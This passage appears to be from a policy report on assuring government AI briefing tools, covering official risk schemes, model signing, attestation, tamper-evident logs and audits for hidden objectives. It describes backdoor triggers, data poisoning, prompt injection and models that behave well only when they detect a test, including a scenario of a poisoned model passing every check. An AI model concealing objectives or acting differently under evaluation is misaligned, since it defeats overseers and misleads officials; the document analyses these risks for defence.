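The three thousand tests have to be independent, so a hundred rewordings of each of thirty questions won't do. Somebody must also judge each answer against the underlying documents, because an answer can mislead without containing a false sentence, as the heart-patient briefing did. At half an hour per answer, the judging would take 1,500 hours, or most of a person's working year, and the supplier may change the model in that time.

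Passing every test doesn't rule out a trigger that the tests do not contain. Suppose the foreign ministry's system drops evidence of sanctions evasion only when a briefing mentions both the neighbouring state and a particular round of talks. If no test question combines the two, the system will pass whether it faces 3,000 tests or three million. The statistical bound would still be correct, because the rate of corruption across all the ministry's questions is tiny. But the briefing for the sanctions decision is likely to mention both, so the minister will almost certainly receive corrupted advice that day.

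Testers can include the triggers they think of, and a threat table helps them choose. But they can't cover every combination of names, dates and subjects, and Hu and colleagues found that ordinary text can be an effective trigger.

### The objection that nobody can estimate p

An attacker can adapt to a ministry's precautions, so the ministry can't estimate the risk of corruption the way an insurer estimates the risk of house fires, which don't respond to the insurer's calculations. Someone who learns which questions the ministry uses for testing will confine the corruption to other questions, and someone who learns where it sets its threshold can look for decisions that fall just under it. The ministry also has no useful record to count from, because there is no public case of a deployed model with a broad planted loyalty. On this view, any figure for p is a guess, and an office that is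 keen to approve a tool will guess low.

The objection is right about p, but an office can still use the inequality by solving it for p. Rough estimates of B, L and d give the highest p that the office could tolerate, and somebody then has to defend the claim that p is lower than that and name the evidence. That person can split p into the chance that anyone has corrupted the system and the chance that this decision is one of their targets. The second chance is very small for a routine speech but might be close to one for a sanctions decision. The claim about a sanctions decision therefore depends almost entirely on the first chance, and tests of the system's answers do little to show that it is low. The ministry needs evidence about who could have changed the system and whether the system in use is the one that was examined.

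The same exercise shows which checks are worth making, because d depends on the kind of corruption. Checking every sentence against its source might catch 99 per cent of invented facts but almost no planted omissions. An analyst who searches the file for contrary evidence before seeing the AI's briefing has a much better chance of noticing an omission. The office can also reduce L. For example, the health minister could extend the scheme to twelve more hospitals and set a date for reviewing it, which limits the damage whoever the attacker is and whatever the value of p.

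If nobody can defend a figure for p, a cautious office can set it to 1. If L is 10,000 times B, the office's checks would then have to catch more than 9,999 of every 10,000 corrupted briefings. In practice, the official would have to check everything and would no longer be relying on the system. The inequality is therefore useful for ranking checks, but it is a poor standard for approving a tool that someone has reason to attack.

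### Four official schemes

Governments generally sort AI uses into bands and set requirements for each band, without putting a number on p. The main rules for US federal agencies are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), better known as memo M-25-21, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. In the UK, *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), from the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), sets out four risk bands, R1 to R4. CDDO calls the document a "reference operating model", but also lists commitments in it that it describes as mandatory. Australian agencies follow the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*, part of the government's AI policy. The EU's AI Act is legislation, and it places duties on both the providers of AI systems and the organisations that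 use them.

| Scheme | Uses that attract the strictest rules | What must come before use | Who signs | Waivers and exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, M-25-21 | Those where AI output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety | Testing and an impact assessment, including review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system | The official who accepts the risk | The agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing; small certified pilots are exempt |
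| UK, band R4 | Decisions with legal or safety consequences, vulnerable people, statutory functions | Privacy and equality assessments, independent assurance and an external audit | A senior responsible owner, with the department's assurance board | A central governance board can approve lower accuracy thresholds |
| Australia | Those that the agency itself rates as high-risk | A finished impact assessment, with the agreed risk treatments in place | An approving officer; a board or senior executive then governs the use | Uses outside the policy's scope need no impact assessment |
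| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Those on a list in the Act, including help for judges with facts and law | An assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements and, for many public bodies, a fundamental-rights assessment | The provider, which assesses its own system for many listed uses | A provider can document that a listed system does only a narrow or preparatory task |

### The American "principal basis" test

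US agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact uses of AI: test the system, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals to people it affects and take feedback from users. An agency that can't comply must stop using the AI function. A chief AI officer may waive a practice if following it would raise the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, certify every year that it is still valid and publish a summary. Biden-era rules also allowed waivers, but the explicit duty to disclose them is new, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

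Whether any of this applies to advice depends on the words "principal basis". OMB presumes that fifteen categories of use are high-impact when they meet that test. They include enforcing sanctions against particular parties and assessing risk to inform bail or sentencing, but not advising a cabinet secretary on whether to impose sanctions in the first place. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both the Biden and the Trump memos to a decade of advocacy that produced the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. That origin may explain the omission, since such rules naturally concentrate on people who are subject to government decisions and give less attention to the quality of what leaders read.

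OMB states that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, but agencies have often treated human involvement as a reason not to classify a use that way. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, advised that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision when an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reported that the advice covers AI tools that assess individual job applicants. OPM added that oversight alone doesn't exempt a tool, because the official's own review has to justify the decision.

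That is a sound principle, since an official who has reviewed everything isn't relying on the tool. But an agency can apply the exemption because it expects a review to happen, and so avoid the testing and monitoring that might reveal whether reviewers catch errors. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, told FedScoop that a tool can have a large effect on an outcome and still escape the high-impact label.

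Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place or switch off the systems concerned. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports what the outlet found when it asked 28 agencies about the deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses and retired four others. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed no completed independent review. The departments of Justice and Homeland Security were among those that had published no update. The Department of Energy relabelled two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, including Microsoft's Copilot, as not high-impact, so the requirements no longer applied to them. It also had one of the few waivers in use, which covered the independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos. Formal waivers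 are probably rare because relabelling is easier.

Even where it applies in full, the memo leaves gaps in protection against tampering. It lets an agency without access to the model test it by sending it questions, or by giving test data to the vendor and receiving the results. In the second case, the vendor sees the test and reports the score. OMB lists adversarial manipulation as a source of risk, but the memo's definition of AI risk excludes the security of training data and model inputs, the targets of data poisoning and prompt injection. Other federal security rules still apply to the computers and software, but an agency could complete all seven practices without asking who might have planted something in the model.

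M-25-21 still applied in August 2026, and OMB has added to it. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until March 2026 to require compliance with the administration's "Unbiased AI Principles" in contracts for language models, and to give staff a way to report answers that breach them. These requirements are the closest the US rules come to addressing slanted answers from AI, and they lapse after two years unless OMB extends them.

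M-25-21 does not cover national security systems, and its high-impact rules don't bind the intelligence agencies, so it leaves out much of the advice that could lead to the largest losses. AI in national security is governed by a separate memorandum of June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, under which commanders and agency heads remain accountable for protecting civil liberties. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported that it also directs agencies to guard advanced models and data centres against foreign adversaries.

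### Accuracy floors in the UK bands

The UK model is unusual in setting numerical thresholds. A system must get at least 70 per cent of test answers right in band R1, 85 per cent in R2, 92 per cent in R3 and 95 per cent in R4. At R4, no more than 1 per cent of answers to representative prompts may contain unsupported claims. CDDO argues that fixed minimum standards help cautious departments, because the most common failure is to deploy nothing when nobody knows what "good enough" means.

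An accuracy of 95 per cent allows one wrong answer in twenty, fifty times the rate of 1 in 1,000 in the worked example. The two figures measure different things, because p counts only corruption that would change a decision, and most wrong answers are harmless slips. Even so, a department could meet the R4 floor with a system that gave corrupted advice on one decision in thirty. Fifty-nine correct answers in a row would support the 95 per cent floor at 95 per cent confidence, far fewer than the 3,000 needed to support a rate of 1 in 1,000.

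A minister's briefing tool might not reach R4, because CDDO places drafting assistants, and meeting summaries that affect decisions, in R2. Departments can deploy certain pre-approved R2 uses without a special board review, whereas R3 and R4 uses need sign-off from the departmental board. The bands depend largely on what the tool does, so a drafting assistant would probably stay in R2 even when the draft concerns a £40 million scheme. A careful department would classify the tool by the most serious decision it informs.

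The UK bands address tampering more directly than the American practices do. CDDO names data poisoning and prompt injection as security risks, and expects attack testing at R3 and independent penetration testing at R4. Its security floor rules out any service with an unmitigated risk of prompt injection, but sets no such threshold for data poisoning.

### Australia's wider net

Australia's scope test is better suited to advice. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) covers any AI that will "materially influence" administrative decisions affecting people or organisations, and any whose failure could do more than insignificant harm. A briefing can materially influence a decision without being its principal basis, so the heart-patient briefing would almost certainly be in scope. The guidance also names the administration of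 justice as an area that needs careful assessment but is not automatically high-risk.

It also addresses ministers directly. When the law requires a minister to make a decision personally, the minister "may not have discharged their duty" if they relied on AI output without proper validation. None of the other three schemes states the consequence for the decision-maker as plainly.

However, agencies rate the risk of their own AI uses. Only a high rating obliges them to have a board or senior executive oversee the use, report it to the Digital Transformation Agency and review it at least once a year. Agencies have until 30 April 2027 to work out which of their existing uses are in scope. An older national framework, published by the Department of Finance, only asks governments to consider outside review in high-risk settings. The government moved towards such review in June 2026, when it set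 up a six-member committee that includes the privacy commissioner and the national cyber security coordinator. According to GovTech Review's *Federal government announces new AI Review Committee* (2026), the committee gives agencies non-binding advice before they deploy new uses that remain high-risk after steps to reduce the risk.

### Courts under the EU AI Act

The AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Several police uses are also on the high-risk list, but policy advice to ministers is not. The classification depends on intended use, and a judge who opens a general chatbot may be using a product that its supplier never offered for court work.

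None of the duties for these listed systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* gives its history). The rules for listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Those for AI built into regulated products follow on 2 August 2028, and some existing systems get a further grace period, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Until the rules for listed uses start, a court that buys a legal research tool can't assume that the Act required the supplier to test it for that purpose.

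Not all critics of the delay want stricter rules. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and complains that the Omnibus postponed them without fixing them.

Once the duties apply, the provider will do most of the required work before the system is used. It must test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance, and state the system's accuracy in the instructions. For many listed uses, the provider also judges whether its own system complies, with no outside assessor. Yorke points out that a public body can become the provider if it builds a tool on a bought-in model and puts it into service under its own name. A justice ministry that did so would be assessing its own tool's compliance.

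### Gaps in 37 official documents

These schemes share a pattern that Yorke, a researcher at University College London, examined more systematically. Yorke analysed 37 documents that were current in late October 2026, 19 from UK public bodies and 18 from EU institutions. They included binding law, guidance and recommendations. Yorke recorded each passage that placed an expectation on public-sector AI, along with who had to meet it and what followed if they didn't. Yorke used AI to help code the passages and checked every entry against the source.

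Under both sets of documents, organisations should test systems before use, monitor them, retest them after changes and have people review the output when the stakes are high. The documents mostly leave organisations to decide what to measure and what result is good enough. The AI Act requires thresholds for high-risk systems but does not set them. As an example of a threshold, a UK testing framework suggests that reviewers should find more than 80 per cent of sampled outputs acceptable.

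Yorke found five matters on which the documents do not consistently say what organisations should report:

- how often answers change when someone repeats the same request. UK audit offices recommend running a prompt several times, but give no measure of agreement and no rule for what to do about disagreement;
- errors that several setups of a model share;
- the effect of leaving disputed cases out of a test, which can raise the accuracy score without improving a single answer;
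- whether differences between individual answers alter the overall conclusion that a policymaker would draw;
- whether the procedure for sending doubtful answers to a human reviewer picks out the right ones.

UK documents mostly make public bodies responsible for checking their own use of AI, while the EU assigns much of the testing to providers. The UK's template for public records of government AI lets a department leave the model specification blank for some off-the-shelf products, so a reader may not learn which model produced the advice. Independent approval exists for particular uses, such as some police biometrics, but neither the UK nor the EU documents require it for AI evidence in general.

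Leaving these choices open can be defensible, because a department knows more about its own decisions than a central rule-writer does. Yorke accepts that discretion is not a failure in itself, and broader duties might cover some of the missing checks. But a department can choose a lenient measure, report a good score and still comply with the guidance, and nobody outside would have the information to object.

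The survey covers written requirements, so it can't show how often departments exceed them or fall short. It also focuses on whether answers are stable, correct and robust enough to support a conclusion. A system with a well-hidden backdoor could do well on all of these, and the survey doesn't establish how many of the 37 documents require a check for backdoors.

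## Confirming that the system in use is the one that was approved

Suppose the foreign ministry tests its briefing system and approves it in March. When the minister reads a briefing on sanctions in June, those tests still apply if the model, its instructions, its document sources and its tools are the same as in March, or if someone has examined every change since. Security engineers can verify much of this with methods borrowed from ordinary software. Each method covers a different stage, from the collection of training text to the answer on the minister's screen.

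### Records of training data

The ministry can start by asking the supplier for a provenance record. For each dataset, the record should state where the data came from, when the supplier collected it, which filters it went through and who could alter it at each stage. The record is most useful after something has gone wrong. In the Open Source Security Foundation's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, describes a future tool for this. When an operator marks a dataset as unfit, the tool would list every model in use that was trained on it.

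A provenance record is weak evidence about the data because the supplier writes it and an outsider can't check it against the finished model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that there is still no efficient way to tie training-data records cryptographically to the resulting model. Repeating the training to check the record would cost about as much as making the model did. Even an honest record might list a public web archive that contains 250 poisoned documents nobody knows about.

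Banerjee and Aarne consider data auditing significantly underdeveloped, and Maruseac's group is still developing a file format for provenance claims. For now, provenance records are probably most useful for private fine-tuning data, because the list of people who can change that data is short enough to check.

### Hashing and signing the model files

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit fingerprint, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different one. No publicly known method can produce a second file with the same fingerprint as a given file.

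Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard that uses hashes to sign a model:

1. The supplier computes a hash of every file in the release. The files can include the weights, the settings and the tokeniser, which splits text into fragments for the model.
2. The supplier lists all the hashes in a manifest.
3. The supplier signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that nobody else should hold.
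4. The department checks the signature with the matching public key, computes the hashes again from the files it received, and compares them with the manifest.

If everything matches, the holder of the key signed these files and nobody has changed them since. But Kliukovkin (2026) points out in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that anything the supplier has ever signed can pass such a check. An attacker who controls the download site could therefore send an older version with a known fault. The department can prevent this by recording the hash of the version it approved and accepting only files that match it.

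The software must also refuse to start the model when the check fails. An attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature, so a missing signature has to count as a failure. Kliukovkin's proposed design checks the files only once, as they arrive, so it would miss changes made later by someone with access to the running server. Checking the files need not delay delivery much. For a 140-gigabyte model, hashing during the download added less than 0.1 per cent to the delivery time, although a separate check afterwards added 53 per cent.

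The signature should cover more than the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates that software wraps around a user's question. Publishers often leave these templates unsigned. Signing the whole bundle, including the templates, and verifying it when the model runs prevents that attack.

Suppliers have moved faster than customers on model signing. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, and Maruseac says that Kaggle, a site for sharing models and data, has built signing into its uploads. Kliukovkin says that enforcement at the customer's end is still manual.

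### Compressed copies

Organisations that run a model on their own machines often use a compressed copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Someone other than the developer usually makes this copy, and the developer's signature doesn't apply to it. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of compressed models on the sharing site Hugging Face. None included enough information about how its files were made for an outsider to repeat the process and confirm the result. By comparison, independent rebuilds reproduce more than 96 per cent of the packages in Debian, a free operating system.

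The missing information was mundane. It included compiler settings, which affect how a computer rounds numbers and therefore the values in the file. Once Liu and Tsai supplied these details for four of the collections, they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit. Better record-keeping would therefore close much of the gap.

A signature from whoever compressed the model would not rule out tampering, because someone who inserts a backdoor during compression can still validly sign the result. It would be safer for the department to compress the signed original itself. It should then test and hash the compressed copy, since that is what officials will use.

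### Attestation by secure hardware

A department can hash files on its own disks, but not files on a supplier's computers. Attestation is meant to solve this by having the supplier's computer produce a signed statement of exactly which software and model it is running.

A department can check which system a computer is running through remote attestation, which depends on a private key that the manufacturer builds into the processor and that the computer's owner can't extract. As the machine starts, it hashes the software it loads, and that software hashes the model. The department then sends the machine a random number, and the processor signs the number together with the hashes. The random number stops anyone from passing off an old signed response as a new one. The department then compares the hashes with those of the system it approved.

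A match is good evidence that a genuine processor had loaded the approved files at that moment. The department still has to trust the manufacturer and anyone with physical access to the machine. It also needs a connection tied to that processor. Otherwise, the supplier could attest one machine and use another to answer questions. The attestation covers only what someone chose to hash. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification* argues that current checks concentrate on the model file and neglect the libraries and drivers it runs on.

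The hardware is on the market, and software for using it with language models is becoming available. According to Kliukovkin, KServe, a widely used open-source system for running models, can now decrypt a model inside protected hardware. But an official who opens a commercial chatbot in a browser typically receives no attestation and must rely on the supplier to say which model answered.

### Why signatures depend on sound cryptography

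Signatures and attestations both assume that nobody can work out a private key from its matching public key. This assumption rests on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. In RSA, an older scheme that is still common, the public key contains the product of two huge primes, and anyone who could recover the primes could sign as the owner. A forger with the supplier's private key could sign a corrupted model, and it would pass the department's signature check.

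That risk became less theoretical on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so patching one product won't remove them. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute. Those standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, rest on different mathematics. Both companies will move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems, rather than several years from now as they had planned.

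The companies did not name the affected algorithms, so a department can't tell whether its supplier's model signatures depend on one of them. Its signature checks are still worth keeping because they stop attackers who lack the new methods, but it has reason to ask which algorithm is used to sign the models, the logs and the hardware statements, and when each algorithm will be replaced. The hardware may take longest to change, because replacing a key built into a processor can mean replacing the processor.

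If forging signatures becomes practical, a signature dated 2025 will prove little unless an independent record shows that it existed before that point. The supplier can sign its older models again under a new standard while the old signatures are still credible. In the meantime, the hash that the department recorded at approval offers some protection, because comparing hashes involves no private key, but the record has to be stored where an attacker can't rewrite it.

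### Instructions, document sources and tools

A department can protect its standing instructions, source list, tool permissions and settings much as it protects model files. It can hash the approved set, set the system to run only with that version, and require a second person to agree to each change. In the foreign ministry, this would make it hard for one political adviser to remove an option from every briefing unnoticed. Two people acting together could still remove it, but the change would be recorded under their names.

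With a hosted service, the department still cannot inspect the supplier's own instructions to the model. The supplier can edit them, as xAI did with Grok, without changing any file that a customer has hashed. The contract would have to give the department a right to see those instructions and to be told when they change.

Document sources are harder to control because they are supposed to change. For an internal archive, the department can record who added each file and when. Nobody can approve web pages in advance, but the system can save a copy of every page it used so that a reviewer can later read the same text. Neither measure stops a prompt injection in a document that arrived through the proper channel, such as a bidder's tender. Limiting the system's tools reduces the damage, because an attacker has fewer options if the system can only search two archives and draft text than if it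 can also browse the web and send email.

Developers of ordinary software have controlled changes this way for decades, and a department could start immediately. There are no common standards yet for signing an AI system's instruction files, though Maruseac expects the existing signing software to need almost no change.

### Pinned versions and notice of updates

A product name doesn't reliably identify the model in use, since "Gemini" or "ChatGPT" may refer to different models in different months. Under a version pin, the supplier agrees to keep serving one identified model until an agreed date and to give notice before replacing it. A department with its own copy of the model can confirm the version by checking the copy's hash. A department using a hosted service without attestation has to rely on the supplier's contractual promise.

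The department can partly test that promise by sending the same questions every week. A large shift in the answers would suggest a new model. But answers vary from run to run even when the model hasn't changed, and a change that affects only briefings about one country would almost certainly go unnoticed.

Pinning also has drawbacks, because an old version keeps the faults that its successor fixes, and suppliers eventually retire old models. A useful notice therefore gives the new version's hash, describes what changed, and sets a period in which both versions run side by side, long enough for the department to decide how much of the approval process it must repeat.

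### Logs that reveal tampering

To answer a minister's question in June about a briefing from April, officials need to know the original question, the instructions, the retrieved passages, the model version, the settings and the answer. A log can hold all of these, but anyone who tampered with the advice may also want to alter the log.

A tamper-evident log makes that difficult by chaining its entries together. The hash stored with each entry covers both the entry and the hash before it:

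hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Altering entry 40 changes h₄₀, which changes h₄₁ and every later hash. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the department sends the latest hash to an outside body every day, perhaps the national audit office. If anyone then changed an earlier entry, the recomputed hash would not match the one the outside body holds. Signing each entry separately would be weaker, because someone could delete an entry along with its signature. Maruseac's group encountered this problem in a proposed format with one signature per line.

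The chain can't show that an entry was true when the system wrote it, and it doesn't cover conversations that a minister held on a private account. Public logs of software signatures work on similar principles and have a similar gap. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) observes that the log kept by Sigstore, a popular signing service, shows who signed a file but not which site distributed it. For ministries, the mathematics is easier than keeping the record secure. A complete record of a foreign minister's questions would be extremely attractive to spies, so the department has to guard it closely.

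### Keeping the supplier out of the running system

Separation goes further than a supplier's promise not to interfere. The supplier delivers the model to computers that the supplier can't reach, so it can't later change the running copy or switch it off. How far a department can achieve this depends on where the model runs.

| Arrangement | What the department can confirm | Who can change the running model | If the supplier withdraws |
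|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the supplier | Little, unless the service offers attestation | The supplier, at any time | Access ends |
| Closed model on computers the department controls | The hash of every file | The department's administrators | The copy keeps running, subject to the licence, but gets no new versions |
| Open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download | The hash of every file, and the weights are open to outside examination | Whoever runs it | The copy keeps running, and others may maintain it |

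The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested the value of separation. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and in March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, warned in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable the model or alter its behaviour during a military operation.

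The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found no support for that warning. According to unrebutted evidence, once Anthropic hands over a model, it can't access, alter or shut down the deployed copy, or see what the military asks it. A deployed model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can update it only by training a replacement. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each replacement before use, without Anthropic's supervision.

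During the case, the government dropped its argument about a mid-operation shutdown and argued instead that Anthropic might supply a poisoned new version. The judge replied that many defence suppliers could secretly add unwanted functions in an update, that this was no reason to single out Anthropic, and that the designation was unlawful.

A month later, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a broader law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority answered Anthropic's point that it has no kill switch by saying that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The dissenting judge thought the law covered only subversive and deceptive acts, not a supplier's open insistence on its terms. Anthropic petitioned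 for a rehearing in October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case.

The two courts disagreed more about the law than about the technology. After separation, the supplier no longer had power over the copy in use, but it still had power over the next version. A department can postpone that version but will eventually want one.

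The sudden withdrawals in this dispute were the customer's decision. After President Trump's order to agencies, OPM blocked Claude immediately and the Treasury removed it within about a week. An office that has approved only one system can lose it suddenly for reasons unrelated to its quality, so it needs a second approved system or a tested way of working without AI.

Open weights offer the most independence from a supplier, but a department has to be careful about whose copy it downloads. Maruseac says that several accounts on Hugging Face offer Meta's Llama models, and that some belong to security researchers who uploaded malicious versions to show that a familiar name doesn't make a model safe. A department that runs its own copy also loses the supplier's help, so it must find and fix more faults itself. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency,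 found in 2025 that the ordinary commercial version of Claude was refusing some of its requests, Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

A hosted service with a pinned version is probably good enough for routine drafting. The ministry has much more reason to pay for a copy it controls for the sanctions briefing, because a supplier or an intruder could otherwise alter the system between the last test and the decision.

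### A poisoned model that passes every check

Suppose that the health department does all of this before its minister asks about the heart-monitoring scheme.

| Date | What happens | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | An employee of the supplier adds fine-tuning examples that teach the model to leave out comparison groups when one device maker stands to gain | No check has begun |
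| 20 February | Training ends, and the supplier hashes and signs the model | The manifest lists the corrupted weights |
| 2 March | The department verifies the signature and recomputes the hashes | Match |
| 5 March | The department's server attests to the model it has loaded | Match |
| 12 June | The minister's briefing reports the fall in readmissions but not the similar fall in other hospitals | Match, as on every day since March |

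Every check has passed, because the server is running the files that the supplier signed, but the model was corrupted before anyone computed the first hash. This order of events is realistic, since Lamerton and Roger planted narrow loyalties through fine-tuning. Liu and Tsai acknowledge that their method has the same limit. If the original weights are malicious, compressing them honestly will reproduce the malicious behavior.

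Confirming that a system has not changed since approval therefore does not show that it was trustworthy when approved. Signing, attestation and version control preserve whatever the department approved, including any faults. Suppose there is a 1 in 500 chance that someone corrupted the model before the supplier signed it, and the same chance that someone does so afterwards. Because both chances are small, the total risk p is close to their sum, 1 in 250. Perfect protection after signing would cut p to 1 in 500, which is still twice the 1 in 1,000 that the minister's office could tolerate in the earlier calculation.

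The checks would still help once somebody discovered the fault. Every office running a model with the same hash would know that it was affected, and the logs would show which briefings the model had written.

### How well developers protect their models

The size of a depends largely on security inside the company that trains the model. The usual yardstick comes from RAND, a US research organisation, which defined five security levels in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*:

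- SL1 should stop amateurs.
- SL2 should stop most professional but opportunistic attackers.
- SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most of those agencies' top-priority operations.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, judges the leading developers to be at roughly SL3, so a determined foreign state could probably get in. It credits Anthropic with some measures of the kind SL4 requires, such as letting only approved programs run. It also lists lapses, including one in April 2026, when unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access on the day of its limited release.

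The companies' own statements are harder to compare. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that one developer's framework refers to RAND's SL2, SL3 and SL4 without specifying the measures for each, because the developer expects them to change. OpenAI promises extra security for models that reach its "Critical" capability threshold, but the essay finds the details vague or missing. None of this is a certified level that a department could write into a contract. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice does not reach SL5, the top of the scale.

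Even a certified SL4 would only partly answer the health department's question, because RAND designed the scale around theft. Limits on outgoing data make it difficult to steal a very large file, but they don't stop a saboteur from bringing in a small amount of text. The 250 documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues would fit in an email. These limits also would not have hindered the interns Maruseac mentions, who sabotaged other interns' training runs by corrupting a saved copy of the model.

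Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent scale for integrity. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme that would extend the top level to cover malicious modification and sabotage as well as theft. Until such a scale exists, a department should treat a company's SL rating as evidence of protection against outsiders and ask separately about tampering: who can add training data, who can start a fine-tuning run, who can sign a release, and whether any one person can do all three.

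## Testing the model for hidden objectives

The health department's poisoned model passed every check on its files because the tampering happened before the first signature. To catch such tampering, someone has to examine the model itself for a *hidden objective*, any aim a model pursues without disclosing it. A saboteur may have planted the aim, as with a secret loyalty, or it may have arisen by accident in training.

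### What behavioural tests do

A *behavioural test* examines only what a model outputs for given inputs. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares giving a model a task and watching what it does to testing a person. Developers depend on such tests because they have no written design to inspect. Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, told Axios that developers grow a model more than they design its behaviour.

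The health department could ask the model to appraise fifty devices twice each, changing only the manufacturer's name. It could hire a red team to try to provoke misconduct as an attacker would. Or it could use a second AI system to write thousands of scenarios, hold the conversations and score the transcripts.

All of these methods are good at showing that a fault is present. If the model leaves out comparison groups whenever one manufacturer's name appears, the department has enough evidence to refuse approval. The results are much harder to interpret when the tests find no fault.

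### Why a clean record cannot establish an absence

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that no behavioural test can establish that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals such an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one.

Suppose there are two versions of the health department's model, one with no hidden objective and one that favours a device maker but behaves normally whenever a request looks like a test. If the department sends both versions the same thousand questions and gets equally good answers, it cannot use those answers to work out which version it has. Asking another thousand questions of the same kind would not help.

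The argument can be put in terms of odds:

odds after a clean result = odds before × P(clean | hidden objective) ÷ P(clean | no hidden objective)

If models conceal hidden objectives perfectly, every model passes the test, and a pass shouldn't change the department's estimate of whether a model has one. Suppose instead that audits detect 40 per cent of models with hidden objectives and pass every model without one. A model with a hidden objective then has a 0.6 probability of passing, so a pass cuts the odds that a model has one by two-fifths. A behavioural test can therefore provide evidence that a model has no hidden objective, but the strength of that evidence depends on how well the model would conceal one, which the test doesn't measure. The rule of three has the same weakness, because it assumes that the model treats test questions like real ones.

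Seth and Sankarapu argue that aviation and medicine can manage with tests that only bound a risk because engineers know fairly well how aircraft and medical devices fail, and because physics and chemistry limit the possible failures. It seems at least as important that an aircraft doesn't fly differently when an inspector is on board, whereas an AI model might behave differently when it is tested.

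They also concede that behavioural evidence is often adequate for narrower claims, such as a limit on a specific ability, a measure of demographic bias or robustness to specified inputs. For these claims, the tester can say in advance which inputs count and what a good answer looks like. The health department could test whether, on device appraisals drawn from last year's work, the model reports comparison groups as often for one manufacturer as for the others. By contrast, the claim that the model has no hidden loyalty covers every input that anyone might send.

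### The audit gap in 21 legal and policy documents

Seth and Sankarapu apply the argument to regulation. They say AI rules increasingly assume that evidence about a model's inner workings is available, while outside evaluators mostly just send the model questions. They use the term *audit gap* for the difference between the access this evidence requires and the access evaluators can get.

The paper ranks access on a five-level scale: the model's answers, supporting documents, partial access to its internals, full access to its weights and training data, and inspection by the state. For each law or policy, the paper compares the level needed to produce the evidence it accepts with the highest level that outside evaluators could routinely get under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. The result is green if evaluators have enough access, amber if special arrangements could close the gap,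 and red if nobody yet offers the necessary access at scale.

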